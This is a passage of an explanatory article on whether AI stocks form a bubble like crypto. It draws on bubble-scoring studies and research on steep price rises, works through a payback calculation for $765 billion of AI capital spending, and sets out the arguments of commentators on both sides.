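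Their opening example is eToys, an online toy shop. In February 2000 its chief executive boasted of "losing money fast on purpose", and the company was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. A year later it was bankrupt. The story that investors believed was largely true, since shopping did move online and Toys "R" Us eventually went bankrupt as well, but it didn't help them predict which company would profit.

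| Condition | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Very high: few people agreed on what tokens were for | High: the technology works, but nobody knows who will keep the profits |
| Pure plays | Almost every token, plus Coinbase and the miners | Few at first; CoreWeave listed in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Inexperienced investors | Most app users joined after bitcoin had passed $20,000 | Many bought shares, but companies and funds supplied most of the money |
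| Persuasive story | Money that no government or bank controls | Software that can do most human work |

Crypto meets all four conditions easily, and Goldfarb thinks AI does too. In the autumn of 2025, the journalist Brian Merchant asked him to apply the scale he and Kirsch had developed to AI. Goldfarb gave it 8 out of 8 and said there was no question that it had the features of a bubble. Merchant discussed the method in *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, an episode of WIRED's podcast. Aviation and broadcast radio were among the closest matches to AI, and both had bubbles that burst in 1929.

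Inexperienced investors are the weakest of the four for AI. Krugman remembers bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s, and he sees nothing similar now. Established companies are doing most of the spending. Bernstein and Cummings also doubted that small investors trade enough to push AI share prices far from their true value for long. Goldfarb could answer that small investors have had easy access to AI shares throughout and bought a lot of Nvidia shares in 2024. A stricter judge might still give AI a 6 or 7.

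The score measures how likely a bubble is, so it can't show how overpriced an asset is today or when its price will fall. It is also open to hindsight bias, as historical studies often are, because Goldfarb and Kirsch already knew which of the 58 technologies had ended in a crash when they scored them. Revenue is not one of the conditions, so crypto and AI could both score 8 even though AI companies earn billions from customers and most tokens earn nothing.

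### What steep price rises predict

People remember the booms that ended badly, which makes a bad ending seem inevitable. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided this problem in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by counting all the steep rises they could find, whatever happened next. They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points.

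In 21 of the 40 cases, the shares then fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years. The chance of such a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20% after a rise of 50% over the market to about half after a rise of 100% and about 80% after a rise of 150%.

But average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept climbing. For example, if half of such investments lose 40% and half gain 60%, the average is a gain of 10%. Someone who avoided every booming industry would have missed the gains as well as the crashes. Wang and Chen draw the same lesson for AI, that a large rise means a greater risk of a crash but not necessarily a low average return.

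Greenwood and his colleagues also found warning signs that helped separate the two outcomes, including volatile prices and companies issuing many new shares. AI had both by late 2026, with two record listings in six months and shares that moved by 8% in a day. Bitcoin's price rose more than sevenfold between the start of 2023 and October 2025, then fell by two thirds. That rise and fall matches the pattern, but the study covered industries that sell things, and bitcoin is a single asset with no sales.

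Prices can also rise and crash without a bubble. Wang and Chen describe a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which investors are learning how good a technology is. While the technology is a small part of the economy, investors can spread the risk by owning other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, and they demand a higher return for bearing the risk, so share prices fall even though the technology has succeeded.

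### What a crash would leave behind

The economic historian Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that overbuilding is a normal part of how major technologies spread. In what she calls the installation period, excited investors pay for far more railways, canals or cables than customers yet need. After a crash comes the deployment period, when other businesses use the infrastructure cheaply and the wider economy benefits. For example, British trains continued to run after railway investors lost heavily in the 1840s.

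AI's promoters like this argument. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill, "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue." In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill writes that technology executives distinguish a good industrial bubble from a bad financial one, and he says AI probably has both.

The writer Cory Doctorow made a similar distinction between crypto and the internet boom in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023). He wrote that the internet crash left cheap servers, cheap offices and thousands of people who had learned to program, whereas crypto would leave very little. That proved too harsh, because crypto miners left buildings with large electricity connections, which AI companies now rent, and stablecoins carry payments for people who need dollars.

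For AI, the argument depends on how long the assets stay useful. Railways and fibre-optic cables last for decades. So do a data centre's buildings and grid connections, but chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and may be worth little after five years. If AI crashed in 2027 and demand took until 2032 to recover, many of the chips bought in 2026 would be obsolete by then. In the meantime, researchers and start-ups would still benefit from cheap computing.

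### Judging AI layer by layer

Wang and Chen think it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is a bubble. They divide it into layers because a chipmaker with a 50% profit margin and a start-up with no customers have little in common.

| Layer | What supports the price | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high profits | A few customers buy most of them, perhaps more than they need |
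| Cloud companies | Existing customers and strong finances | They may be spending mainly to avoid losing ground |
| Data centres and power | Shortages of sites and electricity | Long-term loans pay for equipment that ages quickly |
| Model developers | Very fast growth in revenue | High costs, and rivals with similar models |
| Apps and AI agents | Some save customers a lot of work | Many are thin layers over somebody else's model |

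Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, most likely among highly valued private model developers, apps with thin profits and speculative data centres.

Their paper mostly proposes tests for this rather than running them, and states that it "does not invent empirical results". One test looks for explosive prices, which grow faster the higher they get. Economists have used it to date the start of the internet bubble. On its own, it would do little to establish whether Nvidia's shares are in a bubble, because the company's revenue has also grown about 20-fold in four years. So Wang and Chen propose combining it with estimates of fundamental value, measures of hype and a check on whether the spending can pay for itself. Until someone does all of this, their verdict rests on a careful reading of other people's evidence.

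Evidence since their paper appeared in May 2026 suggests that companies within a layer can differ as much as the layers do. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating costs, while OpenAI's covers less than half. A bubble in model developers might therefore involve only one of the two.

*Russell's Teapot*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that AI is in the final stage of a bubble. It lists four warning signs: AI companies running short of cash, a price war, trouble among private lenders, and high inflation with weak growth. Anthropic has since raised more than $90 billion from its listing alone, which counts against the first sign. The price war looks real, since price cuts have already reduced Anthropic's revenue. The US job losses in November, at a time of high inflation, fit the fourth sign.

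### Can $765 billion of spending pay for itself?

Wang and Chen's payback condition is a simple way to see how much AI companies have to sell. Each year, AI revenue should be at least

capital expenditure ÷ L + running costs + r × K

where L is the number of years the equipment lasts, r is the yearly return that investors and lenders want, and K is the amount of money tied up.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related capital expenditure will total $765 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses $153 billion of value a year. If investors want a 10% return, they need another $76.5 billion. Covering both would take $229.5 billion in the first year, before any running costs.

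| How long the equipment lasts | Lost value per year | 10% return on $765bn | Revenue needed before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $255bn | $76.5bn | about $332bn |
| 5 years | $153bn | $76.5bn | about $230bn |
| 8 years | $96bn | $76.5bn | about $172bn |

The required return shrinks as the equipment loses value. With equal payments over five years, the bill would be about $202 billion a year. If a gigawatt of AI data centres costs roughly $50 billion to build, $765 billion would buy about 15 gigawatts. Running them all year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would add around $11 billion for electricity. Staff, repairs and developing new models would add further costs.

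OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate, which is less than half of $230 billion. The gap is less alarming than it looks because other companies use the equipment too. Google uses AI in its search engine and Meta uses it to choose adverts, and neither reports the benefit as AI revenue. Revenue is also growing very fast.

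But $230 billion covers only one year's purchases. If companies spent $765 billion every year for five years, they would need almost $1 trillion in the fifth year. Goldman Sachs expects yearly spending to reach $1.6 trillion by 2031. The AI companies can meet the condition only if their revenue keeps multiplying for several years.

Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for bitcoin. A miner can work out whether a new machine will pay for itself, but the machine's income depends on bitcoin's price, so the calculation can't show whether that price is justified.

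### Who compares AI with crypto, and why

AI's defenders as well as its critics have compared it to crypto. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said in 2024 that the money pouring into AI had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", as in crypto. *Is AI the new crypto?* (Sloan, 2024) reported his complaint that this was clouding the science. He was distinguishing serious work from the promotion around it, a distinction that also suits the head of a large laboratory competing with start-ups for staff and attention.

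Critics compare AI with earlier bubbles to argue that its prices rest on a story. Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, said that every bubble has a compelling narrative and that he had heard this one in the late 1990s. The business writer Faisal Hoque, in an article summarised by Slashdot, argued in 2025 that AI was in three bubbles at once. He compared the hype bubble, in which promises run ahead of reality, with the excitement over NFTs.

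AI executives tend to choose a comparison other than crypto. When Sam Altman said in August 2025 that investors were overexcited about AI, he compared it with the internet boom. That comparison is more favourable to AI, because the internet lasted while most NFTs became nearly worthless. Crypto financier Mike Novogratz, the founder of Galaxy, said in October 2026 that AI was a huge bubble whose mania had not yet peaked, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026).

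Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises too distant to check, such as those about artificial general intelligence. Deep hype can outlast ordinary hype because there is never a date by which the promise has clearly failed. Bitcoin's promise to replace national currencies works in much the same way, and it survived several crashes.

The strongest evidence that AI is repeating crypto is how investors have behaved. In both booms, small investors bought late, weak companies gained by changing their names, and suppliers or issuers funded some of the demand for what they sold. Prices also rose far beyond what buyers could check, so someone convinced by crypto's story in 2021 and AI's in 2026 may well have made the same mistake both times.

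The argument that the two booms are only superficially alike is that investors were buying different things. Wang and Chen conclude from crypto that some technological stories never produce assets that pay cash. Chips and AI models, however, plainly do produce cash. A guest on the journalist Derek Thompson's newsletter said that an infrastructure bubble would not mean that the models don't work. Mike Lenox, a professor quoted by UVA Darden, considers a bubble and a shakeout normal when a new technology arrives. On this view, the internet boom is a better comparison for AI, because many investors lost nearly everything but the technology still changed the economy.

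The disagreement is mostly about how much customers would buy if AI companies charged enough to cover all their costs, including the $230 billion a year. That test didn't apply to crypto, because its buyers were paying for the chance to resell. AI companies have begun to face it, and so far Anthropic is much closer to passing than OpenAI.
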